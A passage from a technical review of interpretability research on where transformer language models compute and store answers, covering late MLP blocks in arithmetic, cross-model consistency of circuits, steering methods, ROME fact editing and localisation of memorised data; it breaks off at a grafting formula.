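Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that early layers mainly recall facts and later ones reason. Disabling the layers, heads and neurons they associated with recall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling those associated with reasoning lowered accuracy more on reasoning than on recall. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop amounts to four or five questions. Their cross-validation classified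 only layers 1, 2 and 18 as reasoning layers, which fits poorly with the claim that later layers reason.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a set of neurons is specific to addition rather than to a format, the model should use the same neurons for "17 + 25 =" as for a word problem or a line of Python that adds the same numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers ranked neurons separately for each format and operation, using 100 questions that the model answered correctly, and kept the top 200 in each later layer.

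Across formats, the three rankings overlapped most in their top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap fell as the researchers included more neurons. This is consistent with the formats sharing a core set of neurons while each also uses some of its own. Three random selections of 100 from the roughly 14,000 neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B would almost never have a neuron in common.

The researchers report that the shared neurons are both necessary and sufficient for the late part of the calculation. To test sufficiency, they replaced the other MLP neurons from layer 16 on with averages but left attention and all earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons still received the output of those components. The shared neurons also tended to represent the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, such as ranges or remainders.

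The researchers next looked for calculations that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model fails because these neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit for the other format.

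The first part of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. Both runs have the same numbers, so they have the same correct answer. If the neurons' outputs directly raise the score of "42", copying them inserts the answer into the failed run, whichever circuit that run would normally have used. The overlap in the rankings is better evidence for a shared circuit, because it comes from calculations the model solved in each format without copied outputs.

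The way the numbers reach the neurons seems to depend more on format. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted attention in a way that preserved nearly all three-number sums, but the same restriction fails on word problems and code, probably because the model first has to work out which numbers to use and how. So the late neurons may be the more general part of the calculation. However, all the questions in this comparison were arithmetic, and the same neurons could also serve dates, prices or other tasks that involve quantities.

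### Choosing the unit

In an invented example, a late MLP block has 10,000 neurons. Addition depends on 200 of them and colour questions on 200, with 20 in common. Removing the block harms both tasks, and a component circuit for either task contains it. The overlap between the two sets is only 20 of 380 distinct neurons, or about 0.05, so removing one set mostly harms the task that depends on it. An experiment on the whole block can't distinguish this case from one in which both tasks use the same 200 neurons.

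For this reason, a whole MLP block is usually too large a unit for researchers to claim that it belongs to a task. They can make the weaker claim that one task depends on the block more than others do, as addition seems to depend on two blocks in each Gemma model. To test this, they would have to remove few enough blocks that accuracy on the other tasks could still fall further.

Sets of neurons provide the best evidence of specificity, if they cover many different examples and are also tested on other tasks. For arithmetic, the set should also include neurons that apply to only some sums. A single neuron is rarely enough, because it may represent something as general as "the result is even", which the model could also use to answer a question about odd and even numbers.

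Small sets of attention heads can be just as task-specific, but they are evidence about a different part of the process. Two heads that bring 17 and 25 to the last token may be essential for addition and almost irrelevant to science questions, yet the model may not compute the sum until its MLP blocks combine the numbers.

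## Whether the finding holds across model sizes and families

Layer 20 is close to the end of a 24-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. To test whether a result about late MLP blocks holds in another model, researchers must first decide which blocks correspond, then check whether those blocks perform the same computation.

### Relative depth

The relative depth of a block in the $n$th of $L$ layers, counting from 1, is $n/L$. Hanna and colleagues and Balogh count the layers of GPT-2 Small from 0, so the block they call 11 is the twelfth, while Yan numbers the layers of Llama-3-8B from 1 to 32. A label like "layer 19" could follow either convention, so the table gives both possible relative depths for the other three models.

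| Model | Layers | Site | Depth, counting from 0 | Depth, counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 18 onwards, where sums no longer need attention | – | 56% onwards |
| GPT-J | 28 | layers 19–20, arithmetic | 71–75% | 68–71% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | layer 19, capital cities | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | block 31, "an" | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | block 11, greater-than and common words | 100% | – |

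These sites range from just past the middle of the network to the last layer. An error of one layer changes a site's relative depth by 8 percentage points in GPT-2 Small and by about 1 point in an 80-layer model.

Blocks at the same relative depth in different models can do different work. Suppose every model needs 10 layers to bring two numbers to the last token and 5 more to add them, and uses any remaining layers to sharpen the prediction. The addition then happens at depths of 55% to 75% in a 20-layer model but 28% to 38% in a 40-layer model, where the block at 70% only sharpens the prediction. Relative depth would pair blocks that do the same work only if each stage grew in proportion to the whole network.

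The task matters too, since the last block of GPT-2 Small seems to have a different function in the greater-than task than on Wikipedia text. Balogh studied only this 12-layer model, so we don't know whether the last block of a deeper model behaves the same way.

### The same steps with different components

The Pythia models share their architecture and training data but differ in size, which makes them useful for studying scale. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used four tasks: greater-than, name prediction, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and matching a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". For each model, they kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the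 model's performance.

They compared the algorithm itself only for name prediction, in models with at least 160 million parameters. It has three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to direct later heads away from it. Finally, name movers copy the remaining name to the output, while "copy suppression" heads lower the score of the repeated one. To check the last step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

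$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |\text{DE}(h)|}{\sum_{h \in H} |\text{DE}(h)|}$$

where $\text{DE}(h)$ is a head's direct effect on the score difference between the two names, $K$ contains the name movers and copy suppression heads, and $H$ contains all heads. The share was above 70% in every model they checked. Similar measures for the other two steps were generally above 50%, and none of the three shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed.

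The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5 (counting from 0), raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while a head in layer 11 showed more of it. The model has 12 layers, so the behaviour moved from halfway through the network to the last layer. Relative depth is therefore not a reliable guide to function, even within one model.

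Larger models also needed more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, though it was based on only a few model sizes.

The same kind of component can have opposite effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 Small, which hurts performance, but in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps. Finding such a head in a new model is therefore not enough to tell whether it supports the correct answer.

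None of this shows that late MLP blocks keep their roles as models grow. The share compares heads only with other heads. If the name movers and copy suppression heads contribute 3.5 of the heads' total of 5, the share is 70% whether the MLP blocks add 1 or 10. The circuits for pronouns and verbs rely mainly on MLP blocks, but Tigges and colleagues tracked only attention heads because the general behaviour of the relevant MLP blocks is poorly understood. They also caution that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

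### Multiple choice at 70 billion parameters

Some abilities depend on model size, for example answering a multiple-choice question with a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the correct letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion and 1-billion models reached 26% and 25%. When the researchers scored the text of the options instead of the letters, the 7-billion model reached 32%. It had some of the knowledge but apparently couldn't connect an answer to its letter, so it had no working circuit to compare with the large model's.

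The large model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP block. For a component with output $c$, Lieberum and colleagues measured the direct effect on the correct letter relative to the average of all four:

$$\Delta = c \cdot u_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{w \in \{A,B,C,D\}} c \cdot u_w$$

They rescaled $c$ as the model does before applying the output matrix and averaged $\Delta$ over 128 questions. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive effects. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question's answer.

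In Chinchilla, the head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40, at the midpoint of the network. From the last token, it attends to the correct letter in the list of options and copies it to the output. Earlier heads, including one in layer 24, about 30% of the way through the network, appear to direct its attention to that letter by moving information from the text of the correct option to the last token. In the 32-layer Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, the information that determines the letter reached the last token by layer 24, 75% of the way through. The two experiments used different methods, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to look for the same step at the same relative depth in different models.

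Most of the 13 MLP blocks raised only one or two letters when those were correct, and did little for the other letters or even worked against them. These blocks probably respond to the answer to some extent, rather than just favouring a fixed letter. Suppose a block always adds 2 to the score of "B" and nothing to the others. Then $\Delta$ is 1.5 when B is correct and −0.5 when any other letter is correct. These values average to zero if all four letters are correct equally often, and a block with a zero average would not have been among the 45 selected. Lieberum and colleagues did not study the blocks' neurons or inputs, so it is unclear whether the blocks help to determine the answer or only amplify it.

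Their account of the letter heads was more detailed, and they tested it on altered prompts. They proposed that these heads look for "the $n$th item in a list", and found that three dimensions were enough to reproduce how the heads choose between the letters on normal questions. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, patching the heads' simplified attention recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly, and the heads put almost no attention on the labels. The heads therefore seem to combine general information about position in a list with something specific to the usual letters.

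The researchers did not repeat this test for the MLP blocks. But an output that raises the score of "B" can't directly help the model answer "2", so the roles they found for these blocks may also be limited to the usual format.

Total effects were harder to explain than direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and nearly all 45 components had negative total effects when B was the correct answer. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later components may compensate for a patch, but they do not establish the cause.

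### Middle and late layers in mathematics

Two models of similar size can depend on very different layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting all of that layer's attention and MLP weights to zero. They then tested the models on GSM8K and MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems, having them write out their reasoning step by step.

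Removing one of the first layers could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Outside the first and last few layers, the layers whose removal reduced accuracy most were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Without such critical layers, the models lost 60% to 80% of their accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out.

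Nepal and colleagues number layers from 0 in a related analysis of the same layers. If they do so here, Qwen's critical layer is at a depth of 86%, and Llama's are at 50% and 59%. Llama's layer 15 would then be the last layer in the first half of the model, so it would not be a late layer.

The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the base model and versions trained further by instruction tuning, by imitating a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that further training does not change which layers are critical. It is weaker evidence about differences between models, because the versions of each model share a common origin. The eight versions therefore provide only two cases for comparing families.

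The researchers also removed a layer's attention and its MLP block separately in the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP block did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had little effect. In Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both parts mattered. The Llama results fit well with the experiments on sums, in which attention brings the numbers to the last token around the middle of the network and MLP blocks do the remaining computation.

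Some of the models' mistakes also suggest that the removed layers matter for calculation. One problem is to find how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen's answer still had the correct rate of 0.4 pages per minute and the correct next step, dividing 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama gave the result of dividing 20 by 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. These are only two examples. Removing a layer also affects every token the model reads or writes, so they don't show where in the text the missing layer mattered.

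Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place the most important stage in the middle layers. They report the same broad pattern in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT. They recorded the size of each attention head's output at every generated token as the models answered GSM8K questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from both heads together (composition) and how much was available from either head alone (preservation). Heads that scored higher on composition than on preservation were concentrated in the middle layers.

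For MLP blocks alone, composition rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. The sharp peak in the middle appeared only when the researchers included attention. Their measure uses only the size of an output, so it can't distinguish an MLP output that supports "42" from an equally large one that supports "52". The information scores come from a sample of only 10 questions.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues showed models short sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. A probe trained to recognise patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other when its input was what the middle layers had added to the residual stream. This suggests that these layers represent relations between words as well as the words themselves.

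The researchers then removed a layer $s$ and measured how much this changed what each later layer $l$ added to the stream. If $\Delta_l$ is the normal addition and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ the addition after the intervention, the disturbance is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Removing middle layers generally caused the largest disturbances. But a late MLP block that writes an answer straight to the output may hardly disturb later layers, even if the model can't answer without it. $D$ is undefined for the last layer, which has no later layer to disturb. The peak in the middle is therefore compatible with late blocks computing sums. The middle layers may determine which quantities to combine, and later MLP blocks may then combine them.

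### Patching methods that work in only some models

If models were organised alike, a method based on one model's internals should usually work in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the solved examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, taken from a prompt that contains solved examples of a task such as naming antonyms. The researcher inserts it into a prompt without examples, and the model should then perform the task. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds this sum to the residual stream. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 word-pair tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translations. They compared the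 results with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five solved examples.

| Method | Reaches 50% of that accuracy | Reaches 75% | Reaches 90% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Each cell gives the share of model-task combinations that reached the level in the column heading. Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered 90% of the accuracy in only about half of the combinations. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, so larger models were not always harder to control.

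The best layer for inserting a vector and the number of heads needed varied widely between models and tasks. Earlier work had found that about 10 heads were enough in GPT-J. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, function vectors for capital cities had no effect until they included 128 heads, and they continued to improve up to 512, half of the model's heads. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers, the attention design, the vocabulary size and other features, but found no clear explanation for the differences.

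They also tested DoLa, which is more relevant to late MLP blocks because it is based on the assumption that neurons in later layers store facts. DoLa uses the logit lens to compare each token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the normalised score for true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama 7B, but fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. It hardly changed in six of the ten models. In the models they examined most closely, correct and incorrect answers both became likely at the same layer, so a late rise in probability did little to distinguish them.

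These methods act on attention heads, the whole residual stream or the final probabilities, so their failures don't directly show that late MLP blocks behave differently across models. A vector can also fail because it is too weak or the model expects a different format. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that a layer or set of components chosen in one model will work in another.

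### Which models researchers have tested

The table below includes only experiments on late MLP blocks or their neurons, not those on attention heads, whole layers or the whole residual stream.

| Family | Models | Experiment on late MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small, Medium, Large | Patching and ablation for greater-than, capital cities and "a" or "an" |
| GPT-J | 6B | Patching for arithmetic, number retrieval and facts |
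| Pythia | 2.8B, 6.9B | Patching and neuron ablation for arithmetic |
| Llama | 1B to 8B, 70B | Patching and neuron ablation for arithmetic; transfers between two phrasings of a question, up to 8B |
| OLMo 2 | models in *Modular Arithmetic* | Swapping single MLP outputs between additions |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, base and instruction-tuned | Removing small circuits, which for addition consisted of mostly late MLP blocks |
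| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | up to 14B | Transfers between two phrasings of a question |
| Mistral | 7B | Transfers between two phrasings of a question |
| Chinchilla | 7B, 70B | Ablation for facts (7B); direct effects on answer letters (70B) |
| BLOOM | 176B | Removing the last 24 MLP blocks for copying and capitalising colours |

Ahmad and colleagues also found that some late MLP neurons in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models are important for judging whether statements are true. Late MLP blocks or neurons therefore matter for at least one task in every family in the table. The evidence that they compute an answer is narrower, and comes mainly from arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama and from the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. The transfers between phrasings in Qwen and Mistral don't show that the blocks computed the answer.

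Evidence on larger models is also limited. Ruscio and Thompson's comparison applies the same method to 13 models, but none has more than 14 billion parameters. The only larger models in the table are Llama3-70B, Chinchilla 70B and BLOOM, which different researchers tested on different tasks. A difference between these three could come from their size, their family, the task or the method.

No one appears to have published a test of late MLP localisation in a mixture-of-experts model, or in any of the largest models released in 2026. In a mixture-of-experts model, an MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. "The MLP block in layer 20" could refer to different weights for "17 + 25 =" and "17 + 35 =", so a patch between the two prompts might insert the output of experts that the second prompt would not have used. Removing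 one expert might also lead the router to choose another, which could hide the damage. Researchers would therefore have to record which experts each prompt uses, and run the ablation both with the router's choices fixed and with those choices allowed to change.

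## Whether localisation shows where to intervene

If a late MLP block computes and holds the answer to "17 + 25 =", changing that block should alter the answer more effectively than changing another block. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly on facts and memorised training examples, and mostly by changing a model's weights. Unlike a patch, a change to the weights is permanent and applies to every prompt, so a good edit also must not change other answers.

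### Writing a new fact into one MLP block

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix, $W$, in one MLP block. This matrix turns the neurons' coefficients into the block's output. If $k$ is the list of all coefficients at a token, the output is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is the key and $Wk$ is the value. Their key is a pattern across all the block's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key.

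To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 short random beginnings and averages the block's coefficients at the name's last token. The average is $k_*$.
2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats it as the same sort of thing.
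3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$C$ describes which coefficients tend to be large together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and of all matrices with this property, it has the smallest squared error on the keys already in the memory. The correction is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column times a single row.

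In an invented example, a block has two neurons, $C$ is the identity matrix, and we track only how much the block adds to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris". Let $W = (4, 2)$ and let the Space Needle's key be $k_* = (1, 0)$, so the block adds 4 for the Space Needle. To change this to −6, ROME adds $(-10, 0)$ to $W$ and gets $\hat{W} = (-6, 2)$. A landmark with the key $(0, 1)$ still gets 2, but one with the key $(0.3, 1)$ drops from 3.2 to 0.2 because its key partly overlaps with the Space Needle's.

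Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for a model to adopt. After 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases and for 99.1% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalised best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. They took this agreement to confirm that these blocks store the facts. But they compared averages over many facts, which can agree even if the results for individual facts are unrelated. Suppose tracing points to layer 5 for most facts and to layer 18 for the rest,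 while an edit at layer 6 works for all of them. Early layers then look best on both measures, although the tracing result for a fact does not predict whether an edit at layer 6 can change it.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's MLP blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. For each layer, they recorded the largest restoration effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed.

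ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and a related method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers. Edits to layers 4 to 9 generally work well, but tracing placed many of the 652 facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The researchers then edited each fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers between 1 and 28, the last. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

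$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.01 to 0.97 scores about 0.97. If facts are easiest to change where a model stores them, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have the highest edit scores there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score at that layer was −0.13, which is weak and in the opposite direction. At most other layers it was close to zero.

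They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in scores each factor explains. The choice of layer explained 94.7% and the tracing effect 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

Tracing could explain little in these figures, however, because ROME's average score was about 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at layer 28, which has little to do with storage. ROME writes the new value at the subject's tokens, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry it to the end of the prompt.

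Hase and colleagues also found much the same result when they measured success on rephrased prompts or neighbouring subjects instead, used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, set representations to zero rather than adding noise, or traced only the subject's last token.

### Editing problems closer to the tracing experiment

Because causal tracing restores a true fact and ROME installs a false one, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, some much closer to tracing. The table shows all five problems for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

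| Editing problem | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise obscures the subject |

They combined each problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five adjacent layers, with a limit in both fine-tuning methods on how far each weight could move. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success. This left far more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

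The strongest relationship between tracing effects and edit success came from fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% of additional variance, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. That effect is statistically clear but too small to guide an edit. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result. Editing five layers at once, to match the five that tracing restores, didn't strengthen the relationship. Limiting the analysis to facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers didn't strengthen it either.

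The erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that tracing finds where a fact is stored. One would expect removing "Spain" to work best where "Spain" is stored, even if installing "Sweden" could work anywhere.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* doesn't conclude that tracing is useless. Tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Tracing gave less clear evidence about which type of component to edit, since both MLP and attention blocks can have large tracing effects, and separate editing experiments were needed to show that MLP weights are the better target. It did not predict the best layer to edit for a given fact. Some later users of ROME skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of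 a software toolkit.

### How an edit can work where nothing was stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose the blocks that hold the original fact give "Seattle" a lead of 6 over "Paris", and an edit to a different block shifts the balance by 10 towards "Paris". The model now answers "Paris" by a margin of 4, although it still stores and retrieves "Seattle". The success of the edit shows that the edited block can influence the answer, as many other blocks can.

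Hase and colleagues state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a narrower conjecture, that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues admit that their version would be surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input and a transformer's layers can't be rearranged at will. Lad and colleagues later found that models still work fairly well when neighbouring layers are swapped, which makes the hypothesis somewhat less surprising, at least over short distances.

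Overriding is enough to correct an outdated answer, but not to remove a home address from a model, because the address may come back when someone asks in a different way or trains the model a little further.

The editing results are less informative about late MLP blocks. ROME acts at the subject's tokens, whereas the late blocks that matter for sums act at the last token. Meng and colleagues also say they did not investigate numerical knowledge. The experiments therefore undermine the inference that a block should be edited because it matters, but they don't test whether editing a late block could change a sum.

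### Mislabelled images

Memorised training examples are the most literal kind of instance-specific information. If a network learns to label one photograph of a cat "truck", it must have stored information about that photograph, because no general rule could produce that label. Earlier work on image classifiers had concluded that the last few layers store this information.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested that belief on three image datasets with two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and trained the networks until they had learnt nearly all of these labels. They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Before the 30th epoch, the networks predicted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, so resetting a layer that stores them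 to before that point should make the network lose them. Resetting the final layers had little effect.

They also reset one layer at a time to its untrained state and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last ones, the network then gave nearly 100% of the wrong labels again, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must therefore already have contained what was needed to produce them. If the wrong labels don't come back, the result is ambiguous, because the layer may have stored them or retraining may just have found a different solution for the correct images.

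Single neurons gave a clearer result than layers. For each image, Maini and colleagues removed the most important neurons (or channels, in convolutional networks) one at a time until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were spread across many layers, in about the same proportions for both kinds of image. A network can therefore concentrate a memorised label in a few neurons without having a layer for memorisation.

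The final experiment used a training procedure that fixed in advance where memorised labels would be stored. Some neurons were always active during training, while others were active only for the images assigned to them. Switching off the assigned neurons after training cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network now misclassified odd or ambiguous pictures, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Location shows where to intervene in this network, but only because the training procedure put the memorised labels in known neurons.

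### Memorised text

Language models also memorise passages word for word. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, first tested whether localisation methods can find memorised text when its location in the model is known. They trained only a random 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors in a model's MLP blocks, across all layers, until the model had memorised a sentence about something new, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. Then they used five methods to look for the neurons responsible.

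All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons can be switched off while the model still reproduces the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method was allowed to select 0.5%, it found over 80% of those storing the sentence in three of four models, compared with the 0.5% a random choice would find.

In this control, randomly chosen vectors were enough to hold a whole sentence, which fits the idea that many places in a model could store the same thing. But the vectors were spread over every layer, so the experiment doesn't show that any single late block could have held the sentence alone.

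Nobody knows which neurons store the passages that models memorised during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues therefore switched off the neurons each method identified and measured how many words of the passage the model still got right, and how well it still recited other passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons. Integrated gradients is the method behind "knowledge neurons".

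| Model | Neurons chosen by | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Random choice | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The chosen neurons matter much more for the target passage than for others, but they aren't exclusive to it. Removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and the experiment doesn't show which.

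Chang and colleagues also tested whether a passage is stored in a single layer of GPT-2 XL. They compared removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers with removing the same total, about 300 neurons, from one layer. Spreading the removal across layers erased the passage more effectively than concentrating it in any one layer, early or late, except layer 1. Removing neurons from layer 1 also severely damaged other passages.

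Other studies of memorised text point to different layers. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Stoehr and colleagues linked memorised passages to the lower layers and to one attention head there, while Menta and colleagues reduced word-for-word recall by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. Neither result singles out late MLP blocks. The two results are compatible, since early layers could identify a passage and late layers could then copy its continuation.

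### Wrong labels in language models

To see whether the answer depends on the kind of memory or the kind of network, Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, brought the mislabelling experiment to text. They fine-tuned four language models of 12 layers each on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, with 15% of the training labels changed. Four methods then had to find the layers responsible:

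- retraining layers on correctly labelled texts;
- swapping in layers from a model trained with the original labels;
- measuring which layers would have to change most to forget the wrong labels;
- training probes to tell mislabelled texts from the rest.

One test of these methods used models in which only two layers could learn the wrong labels. Swapping and retraining nearly always found one of the two. The gradient and probing methods ranked one of them first only a little over 60% of the time, and in one model the gradient method was barely better than guessing. A researcher who relied on gradients alone could easily have identified the wrong layers.

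In normally trained models, changing any one layer usually restored fewer than 15% of the wrong answers that changing all 12 restored. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, completely undoing the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, particularly in tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Deeper layers mattered more for sorting texts by topic and, more generally, for tasks where the model did well on new examples. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

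Dankers and Titov also tracked how the network represents the texts at each layer. In the first layer, the representation of a mislabelled text is similar to those of other texts in its true class. It then moves towards the class of its wrong label, a little at every layer. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this shift in every task, while replacing the top six stopped it in only a few.

This explains why early layers rank highest, but it also makes the ranking harder to interpret as a map of storage. Replacing an early layer changes the input to all the layers above it, so the change can prevent work that those layers would have done. A label that a text acquires gradually over 12 layers has no single place, even if one place is best for stopping it. (The wrong labels were also random, and a model may handle genuine exceptions such as sarcasm differently.)

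### Where localisation has helped

Fine-tuning provides a more favourable case, because one can see exactly which weights changed. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) proposes a test called grafting. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ lists a model's weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ its weights afterwards, and $\gamma$ contains a 1 for every weight in a chosen region and a 0 for every other, the grafted model has the weights

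$$\bar{\theta}(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

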